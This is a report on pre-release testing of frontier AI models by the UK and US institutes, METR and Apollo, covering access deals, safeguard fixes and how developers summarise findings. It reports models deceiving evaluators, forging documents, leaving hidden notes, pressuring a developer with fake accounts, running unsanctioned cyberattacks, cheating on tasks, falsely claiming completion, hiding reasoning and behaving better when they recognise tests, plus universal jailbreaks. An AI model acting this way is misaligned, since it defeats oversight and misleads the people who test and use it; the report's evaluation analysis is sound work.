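In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the first AI safety summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park that November, governments and leading developers backed a statement that they should work together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. The statement set no minimum level of access and no penalty for a company that gave none.

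Developers were slow to grant access. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the UK institute any pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, announced that the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and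 had published a report on each. The Claude report appeared about four weeks after launch and the o1 report about two weeks after, so the developers could use the findings when deciding whether to release, but customers could not read them at launch.

MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported in May 2026 that the institute had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The same month, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The institute now focuses on what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That list does not include the societal harms in the Bletchley statement.

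The UK government published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. These are not legally binding, and they describe cooperation in general terms without setting out how the institute gets to test a particular model. The table shows what is publicly known about each arrangement.

| | Bletchley statement (2023) | First US agreements (2024) | US agreements as of May 2026 | UK institute's arrangements |
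|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | The next generation, before and after release | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Models before release, some with safeguards switched off |
| Length of access | Not specified | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Scope | National security, safety and society | Capabilities and safety risks | Mainly national security | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the model's own conduct |
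| Who receives results | Not specified in detail | The institute and the developer, with UK involvement | The developer and several federal agencies | The developer and the UK government |
| Who may publish | Not specified | Not announced | Not announced | Terms not announced, but the institute does publish |
| How to leave | Not binding | Not announced | Not announced | Access is voluntary |
| Full text public | Yes | No | No | Only the general memoranda |

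The gaps make an institute's silence about a model even harder to interpret, since readers cannot tell whether the developer had a contractual right to keep the results private.

The entry on safeguards is also easy to misread. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters that block them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon needs a version without these protections, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. NIST reports that developers frequently supply such versions. Tests of these versions show how much harm is possible if someone gets round the safeguards, but not how hard the safeguards are to get round. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, the UK's AISI warned that its results did not reflect how the models perform for the public, with safeguards on.

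### Forty evaluations and a handful of reports

By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST gave the total but did not list the evaluations. The total seems to include tests done after release, so the number of pre-deployment evaluations may be well below 40.

Very few of these evaluations have a public report. The two joint reports from 2024 remain the best known on American models. The institute has also published assessments of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, but the total is still far below 40. There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A detailed account of how a model helped to plan an attack could help an attacker, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. But a report can leave out the method and still state which model the institute tested, for which risks, for how long and with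 what general result.

Officials can learn a lot from evaluations that the public never sees. Evaluators from other departments can take part in the US tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary improvements to products, and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. None of these purposes requires publishing the evaluations, so an institute may be doing its job well while the public has no more reason than before to trust a release.

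The institutes have been modest about what their tests establish. The UK institute's founding policy paper, from November 2023, described it as "not a regulator" and stated that its evaluations would not aim to designate any AI system "safe". In their joint reports of 2024, the US and UK institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. Treating a government test as a safety certificate therefore goes against the institutes' own caveats, though few people who hear about a test will have read them.

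### How the US institute went quiet

The US institute changed leaders several times in 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), the institute has no permanent legal standing, and the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April. Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the post. White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of AI.

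His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the institute. By October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

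In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, two former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. It has little of either, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK institute receives.

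By August the institute had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress had begun to ask why. In late November, NIST's page about the institute featured its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. The model's developer, Z.ai, had let anyone download it, so the institute could test it without the company's permission. Reports on Chinese models also suit the institute because its duties include defending American companies against what the administration considers unnecessary foreign regulation. A critical report on an American model could embarrass a company whose cooperation the institute needs.

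That does not prove that any developer asked for the halt. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support, which suggests it did not want the testing to end. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute. Staff shortages, security worries, political control or some combination of them could explain the silence.

Whatever the cause, readers can no longer infer anything from the institute's silence about a particular American model. If the developer announces that the government tested the model, readers have no findings to compare with that announcement.

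### The dispute over British access

The UK institute depends on American developers for most of the models it tests, and they can easily exclude it. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access beforehand. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations did get access. METR was able to test the model before release.

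Three weeks later Politico reported a likely reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, and defended the policy by saying "because they're American companies".

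Cairncross heads the office that made this request, and he was one of the two officials Lutnick had invited to help manage the US institute. The request would have put that institute first in line. There is a reasonable security argument for this order, since a model that can find weaknesses in software might find them in American government systems. But even a few weeks' delay can mean that the British testers see a model only after its release.

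On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the UK institute would not get to test these models, which would make this the second time in a month that Anthropic had left it out.

Yet the institute had kept some of its access. On 28 September AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), based on tests it had run before the model's public release, in which some of the safeguards were switched off. OpenAI could have allowed this without defying the White House, by sharing the model before the request or after American testers had finished with it.

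The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had then backed down (summarised in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). American developers could again give the UK institute early access without displeasing the White House. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately commented.

OpenAI, at least, has cooperated since. On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in mid-November, and for two earlier OpenAI models. It had tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run. The institute needed OpenAI's help because the versions it tested had their cybersecurity safeguards disabled and are not available to the public. It is less clear whether the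 institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before the launch.

It is also unclear how far Anthropic has resumed cooperation. In April the institute tested an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found that it was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The December results covered only OpenAI's models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute wrote that it expected to test other developers' models. The White House's change of mind removed an obstacle to British testing but did not oblige Anthropic or any other developer to allow it.

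### Does dependence make an institute timid?

An evaluator that can lose its access has a reason not to offend the company that grants it. Even without suppressing a finding, it could describe a failure in vaguer language, drop a test the developer dislikes, or wait until after the launch to publish. The developer would not have to threaten anything, because the institute's staff know they will want to test the next model too.

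This pressure does not seem to have silenced the UK institute. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colour, so readers could not tell whose model had done badly. But in September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. After that report, OpenAI still let the institute test the next version with safeguards disabled.

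The institute has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations considered Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because Anthropic had trained them better or because they could tell they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, those models may behave badly outside tests.

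These examples come from what the institute chose to publish, so they cannot show what it left out or toned down. But an institute that mainly wanted to please developers would probably not have published them. It may be bolder than a private evaluator because it has a secure budget and the backing of a government that can put pressure on a company in other ways. A developer that excludes it also risks bad publicity. The *Financial Times* reported the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 within nine days of the launch.

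That publicity protects the institute only if people can tell why it was excluded. In the case of Mythos 5.1, two possible explanations are the White House's policy and the pause in some outside cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic had announced after an incident during a UK test. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic wanted to punish the institute for unwelcome findings. But a company that did want to could give similar reasons, and outsiders would struggle to prove that those reasons were false.

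The US institute faces pressure from developers, whose consent it needs, and from the administration its officials serve, which removed one director within days and has its own quarrels and friendships with the companies. A finding that nobody in the industry objects to may still be unwelcome in the White House. Giving the institute legal power over developers would not reduce this political pressure.

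### Is consent better than access by law?

Supporters of voluntary testing reply that it has given governments earlier and deeper access than any law does. Anthropic's September 2025 account of its work with the two institutes is good evidence for this. The company said it gave government testers prototypes of its safeguards before launch, versions of its models without any protection, and internal documents about known weaknesses. Companies seldom volunteer that much to an inspector who can fine them. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic fixed flaws the US institute found, which suggests that the access had some practical use.

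American law has little comparable to this. President Biden issued an order requiring developers to report on their testing, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute meant to secure supplies for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The act lets the government put its own contracts first, subsidise production and gather information from industry. Ball and Frazier consider it a poor basis for compulsory testing because they think none of these powers neatly covers a demand to hand over a model. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but does not give the state a right to test an unreleased model.

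The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and demand access through a software interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. On paper, this is deeper access than an institute can insist on under a voluntary agreement. But the Act mainly covers models already on the European market, and the office may use the power only for certain purposes, such as checking compliance when a company's documents are not enough. So the claim about earlier access remains true when compared with European law, but the claim about deeper access is true only of what developers have chosen to share, not of what a government can require.

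China is the clearest exception on timing. Its regulators have required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and officials have tested models before allowing companies to launch them. Much of that testing checks whether a chatbot gives politically acceptable answers. China's example shows that a state can compel testing before launch, but it doesn't show that a state will use that access to look for the dangers that concern the American and British institutes.

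The comparison also leaves out why developers consent. Ball and Frazier advise them to accept a voluntary testing period partly because it is the arrangement most likely to prevent a compulsory one. If companies give generous access because they fear a law, then that access is partly a result of the threat and may shrink if the threat fades. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and according to ABC News his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

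Voluntary access has worked best when the developer, its own government and the institute all wanted the test. The events of September 2026 showed how much access the UK institute could count on when one of them did not. A legal right to test would be more dependable, and developers could still share more than it required. The British government seemed to accept this in November 2024, when its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to make the companies' testing commitments legally binding. Almost two years later, access was still voluntary. The reach of such a law would also depend heavily on its wording. A rule that applied only to models released in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to organisations in the United States.

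## Have outside evaluations changed what AI companies release?

OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly fixed their safeguards after outside evaluators found ways around them. Cases in which an evaluator changed the decision to release a model are much harder to find. Most public information about both kinds of change comes from the developers, who often had other reasons to make the changes they describe.

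### Repairs to safeguards

In September 2025 both companies published accounts of their work with the US and UK institutes. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US institute got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. An attack using these flaws worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

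OpenAI would surely have fixed such flaws whoever reported them, so the institute's contribution was to find them. Its staff at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They discovered otherwise by combining expertise in conventional hacking and AI. OpenAI had launched the product without noticing the problem, so the flaws might have remained for some time. But a one-day repair costs a company very little, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would treat advice that was expensive to follow.

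The UK institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI addressed some by changing the product, and others by enforcing its policies differently or retraining its filters. OpenAI says the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The company also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on them, so it might have found some of the weaknesses without the institute.

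Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers found weaknesses before and after launch, and Anthropic patched several of them. One discovery was a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many requests. Anthropic decided a patch was not enough and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. This was probably the most demanding change either company described.

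Official statements add little independent confirmation. NIST (2025) credited the US institute's work with "concrete security improvements", but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did much the same. The companies had reason to flatter their government partners, but they were also admitting that outsiders had broken their safeguards, and the institutes could have objected to anything false.

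The UK's AI Security Institute has evidence that some safeguards have improved. In its trends report, it compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain harmful requests, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from the institute's own work. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested.

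### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research gave the clearest known advice against deploying a model in 2025, after Anthropic hired it to test an early, unfinished version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo tested for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues an aim that its developer or user would not want. It placed the model in invented workplaces where deception would help it reach a goal.

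Anthropic published Apollo's results in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some tests it forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later versions of itself. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but because it deceived so often, Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

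Anthropic did not release that snapshot. It had already seen similar behaviour in its own tests, and blamed most of it on the model's willingness to obey harmful instructions. It then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only set of training examples that included such instructions. Anthropic fixed the problem with several kinds of further training and released the finished model in May 2025.

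Apollo Research's advice may have changed very little. Anthropic knew about the problem without Apollo, and a developer normally keeps improving an early snapshot before launch. A month later, Apollo's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) described the advice as a "soft recommendation" to hold the snapshot back until Anthropic had investigated and done more safety training. Apollo was still unsure whether it had been too cautious, because it had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards would accompany it.

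Anthropic launched Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the finished version. Based on similar tests of its own, it believed the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic would hire Apollo, receive such advice and then not bring Apollo back for the final tests.

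Apollo tested the released model and, with Anthropic's permission, published a comparison four weeks after launch. The rate of scheming had roughly halved when the instructions gave the model no goal, or gave it one without stressing it, but was still higher than in any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When the instructions insisted that nothing but the goal mattered, the rate had not changed significantly. Anthropic's fixes had partly worked, but customers were already using the model by the time outsiders could confirm this.

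### Similar findings, different decisions

In April 2026 the UK institute tested two models with similar hacking ability, and their developers made opposite release decisions. Transformer reported that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, while OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 to the general public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Anthropic clearly narrowed its release, but this seems to have been the company's own choice. If the institute's findings had determined how the models were released, the two companies would probably have made the same decision.

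OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card also includes a bad result from Apollo, which found that the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of attempts, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Apollo did not treat this as a reason to stop the release, since it found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI launched the model.

GPT-6 Astra is a stronger candidate for a case in which an outside finding changed nothing. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The UK institute's finding about its simulated attacks was known by then, since Futurum Group discusses it as part of the safety information OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both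 results could be right, because the tests were different. OpenAI may have made unannounced repairs, but it did not delay the launch over the institute's finding.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI withheld the next version. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to press ahead without asking the user's permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

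Both reports attribute the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers, and neither mentions an outside evaluator. OpenAI was also under other pressure. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and technology executives were about to meet the president.

Outside testing could still have had an indirect effect. The second fault resembles what UK AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, and the institute published its evidence on the day the news broke. Its findings may have led OpenAI's staff to look harder for the fault in the next model, but this is a guess, because OpenAI has not said where its researchers' concerns came from.

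### How much time evaluators get

In 2024, evaluators were often asking for any access at all. The blog AI Lab Watch pointed out that in the first half of 2023 METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, but seemed to have had no special access since. Evaluators now test many more models, though developers seldom disclose how long the testing lasts.

| Evaluator and subject | Access | Relation to launch |
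|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April 2026 | Ended two weeks before launch |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days | Before launch |
| UK institute, OpenAI's biological safeguards | May to August 2025 | Continued through two launches |
| US institute, ChatGPT Agent | Length not disclosed | Early access, then attacks on the released product |
| Apollo, Claude Opus 4 | Length not disclosed | Early snapshot before launch, finished model compared afterwards |

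SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had eight days to test two versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released. It could not say whether a determined user would get past the safeguards, because it had not tested that systematically. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something dangerous remained a critical concern, and it intended to repeat its tests on the released version.

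A company can adjust a filter in days, but retraining a model to behave differently may take much longer. By the last few weeks before release, the company has usually also planned the announcement and prepared its customers. A delay costs the company most at that point, and an evaluator with eight days of results may not have strong enough evidence to justify one.

Late testing can leave a repair unchecked, as happened with GPT-5.5. The UK institute developed a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem then kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's repair. OpenAI could have postponed the launch until the problem was fixed.

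Earlier testing also has a drawback, because the model will change after the evaluator examines it. Apollo tested Opus 4 early enough for its advice to matter, but its results no longer described the model that customers received. The UK institute avoided this problem in its work on biological safeguards by continuing for months and testing each repair. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member companies engage outside assessors when they expect the most useful results, and that this work cannot replace internal processes. The developer therefore decides whether an evaluator arrives early enough to influence more than the safeguards.

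### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator with plenty of time can still get a misleading result if the model behaves better during tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish testing from real use and adapt its behaviour. For instance, a model may detect an implausible date or file size.

Some models mention their suspicions in the reasoning they write before answering. OpenAI reports that Apollo found at least moderate signs of this in 22.1 per cent of samples from GPT-5.5, up from 17.3 per cent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

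To find out whether such suspicions affect behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed the passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions, in which the model hid or misrepresented something important, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is good evidence that the suspicion itself improved o3's behaviour, although it comes from one model in artificial situations.

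A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model expressed such awareness in 0.8 per cent. An evaluator who could read only the model's answers and reasoning would have missed most of these cases. Apollo Research therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the figures come from Anthropic.

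In the earlier numerical example, where the review flagged 80 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, a clean result lowered the risk from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. If half of the unsafe models recognise the test and behave as well as safe ones, the review flags only 45 per cent of unsafe models. A clean result then leaves a risk of about 13 per cent, though the evaluator's report would look the same.

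Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Scheming research*, its list of contributions to developers' system cards. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the model recognised tests too often for the results to be meaningful. The post criticises Anthropic for mentioning this as a procedural footnote when it should have been treated as a warning. Anthropic released the model anyway. Without an assessment, it could not claim a clean result from Apollo, but it also had no specific fault to fix.

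Unrealistic tests weaken an evaluator's position even when the model does badly. Anthropic called the deception in the Opus 4 snapshot "highly concerning", but also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios used placeholder company names and instructions to pursue a goal above all else. Anthropic was right that such scenarios are weak evidence of how often a model will deceive ordinary users, but a developer that wanted to launch could use the same argument to dismiss a serious warning.

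### Has an evaluator ever stopped a release?

There seems to be no public case of a developer cancelling or postponing a release mainly because an evaluator without veto power advised it. Opus 4 comes closest, but Apollo's advice concerned an unfinished version, and Anthropic had already seen the problem. Developers do sometimes give up a planned launch over safety, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, but in that case the known objections came from the developer's own staff.

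If an evaluator stopped or delayed a release, outsiders could easily miss it. Developers publish system cards for models they release, so a model that an evaluator had stopped might never get one. All 16 entries on Apollo's list, which runs from August 2024 to July 2026, come from system cards for released models. A company that postponed a launch by a month on an evaluator's advice would probably not announce it, and outsiders might never have known the original date. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that evaluators never have this influence.

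The evidence that outside evaluations improve safeguards is much better, because both companies named specific weaknesses and described their fixes. Those fixes took engineering work, but there is no sign that any of them delayed a launch. The known cases don't show whether an outside evaluator could persuade a company to accept a delay.

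## Are the evaluations used as reassurance they do not support?

An evaluation that leaves a release unchanged can still affect what people believe about the release. For a few releases of 2025 and 2026, both the evaluator's findings and the developer's account of them are public, so readers can compare the two. The developers' long safety documents mostly report the findings fairly, but their short summaries report them less fairly. The loosest claims come from journalists writing about government reviews with unpublished results.

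### What evaluators found and what developers said

The best-documented case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed in June 2026 and released publicly in July. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

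METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. It also warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises most of this accurately and links to METR's report. It omits the warning about oversight and adds OpenAI's own view that the cheating may reflect both better instruction-following and training that made the model more persistent. Its introduction states that the model does not reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR had said only that the model did not reach "Critical", the level above. OpenAI does not attribute its stronger claim to METR, but a reader who finds METR's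 evaluation in the chapter on self-improvement could easily assume that METR agreed.

The UK institute tested the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, though its testers had information that real attackers would lack. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The system card reports this near the end. Its introduction, which lists the "six most important things to know", mentions that outside testers looked for gaps and that OpenAI fixes the jailbreaks people report, but not that the institute got past the safeguards in every round.

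The introduction is also selective about hacking ability. OpenAI put the more comforting point first, which is that the models could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. That is true, but so are the institute's finding that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and its judgement that Sol could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

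Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a different weakness. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of the model automating research, because it could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The judgement may still have been right, but the review showed readers how little measurement supported it.

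| Release | Finding | Caveat | What the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo found frequent deception in an early snapshot and advised against deploying it | Unfinished model, artificial scenarios | Anthropic printed the advice in full view, then relied on its own tests of the finished model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | METR found that the case for low research risk rested mainly on a staff survey | Only 16 respondents | Anthropic called the risk very low |
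| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | METR could not measure the time horizon, but did not expect fully automated research | Partly OpenAI's own data; not formal oversight | OpenAI gave a fair summary without the warning about oversight |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round | Testers knew more than attackers would; more jailbreaks likely | OpenAI disclosed this late in the system card, but not in its introduction |
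| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR agreed that research risk was low | Mostly Anthropic's information | Anthropic cited "external testing" with consistent findings |

Anthropic's treatment of Apollo's advice is the fairest use in the table, because it published a damaging judgement that readers might otherwise never have seen. Anthropic's sentence about Mythos 5.1 is the clearest overstatement, though a mild one. No developer in these cases claimed that an evaluator had declared a model safe. OpenAI's launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), did not name its outside testers, and it conceded that no evaluation can represent every real use.

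The table covers four releases from two companies, chosen because the evaluator's findings and the developer's statements were both available. They are not a representative sample, and choosing them this way probably favours companies that disclose a lot. Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 mentioned external testers without naming them, so readers could not check what Google said against a tester's own account.

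### Why comforting results are the more fragile ones

Even an accurate summary can lead readers to conclude too much if the model behaved differently because it was being tested. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a way to decide which claims survive this problem. They define the evaluation differential (ED) as the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions, *P<sub>T</sub>*, minus its rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use, *P<sub>D</sub>*. The rate that matters to the public is therefore

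$$P_D = P_T - \mathrm{ED}$$

In one hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and its developer claims a rate below 10 per cent in real use. If test-like conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25 per cent, so the developer's claim is false even though the test result is correct.

An average score cannot show whether a model behaves better in test-like situations than in realistic ones. Suppose one model behaves well in every test-like situation and badly in every realistic one, while another behaves well half the time in both. Each scores 50 per cent on an equal mix of the two. Evaluators can tell the models apart only by comparing how each behaves in the two kinds of situation.

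Evaluations give stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it rarely misbehaves. METR saw Sol cheat on its tasks, and the UK institute broke Sol's safeguards. Those findings hold even if Sol recognised the tests, but a finding of good behaviour may not. The institute found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, though the model showed signs of recognising the test in about 3 per cent of those runs. OpenAI relayed the institute's advice to interpret the result cautiously, but many readers will remember only that the institute found no sabotage.

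### "Approved" and "cleared"

OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers, at the Trump administration's request. The US institute spent 12 days testing the models and meeting OpenAI's engineers. When OpenAI released them to everyone, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, wrote that the government had "signed off". The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department "clears" the model. But the White House said that "no formal permission or clearance was required", according to Noqta's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna to the Public* (2026).

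The journalists had some reason for their wording. OpenAI waited until the review was over, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks. The word "approved" fits Anthropic's Mythos 5 better. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had effectively banned that model two weeks before the administration allowed a limited release.

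More seriously, "cleared" suggests that the model met some standard. In late June the government was still developing its framework for such reviews, and it later kept the finished version secret, as CBS News reported. Readers in July therefore could not find out which risks the review covered or what result would have counted as a failure.

Press coverage can also make an evaluation sound more alarming than it was. Callahan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, used "cleared" as an accusation. The article reported that Sol hid its reasoning in 76 per cent of the cases in which it continued an act of sabotage. It did not mention that every run in that test began with sabotage already under way, or that Sol continued it in only about 1 per cent of them.

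Reporters handled METR's findings more carefully. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gave all three estimates and explained that METR trusted none of them. METR had published its doubts in plain language, so reporters could repeat them, whereas the government had published nothing comparable.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also questioned a reassurance from METR itself. METR had called it a "reassuring sign" that OpenAI detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would also detect worse tendencies. The argument has some force because OpenAI could have kept the incidents to itself, but catching a model that cheats openly is weak evidence that the company could catch one that hides its intentions. METR partly acknowledged this when it wrote that it might worry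 more if future models misbehaved less visibly. An evaluator can therefore contribute to false reassurance without any help from the developer.

### Customers and legislators

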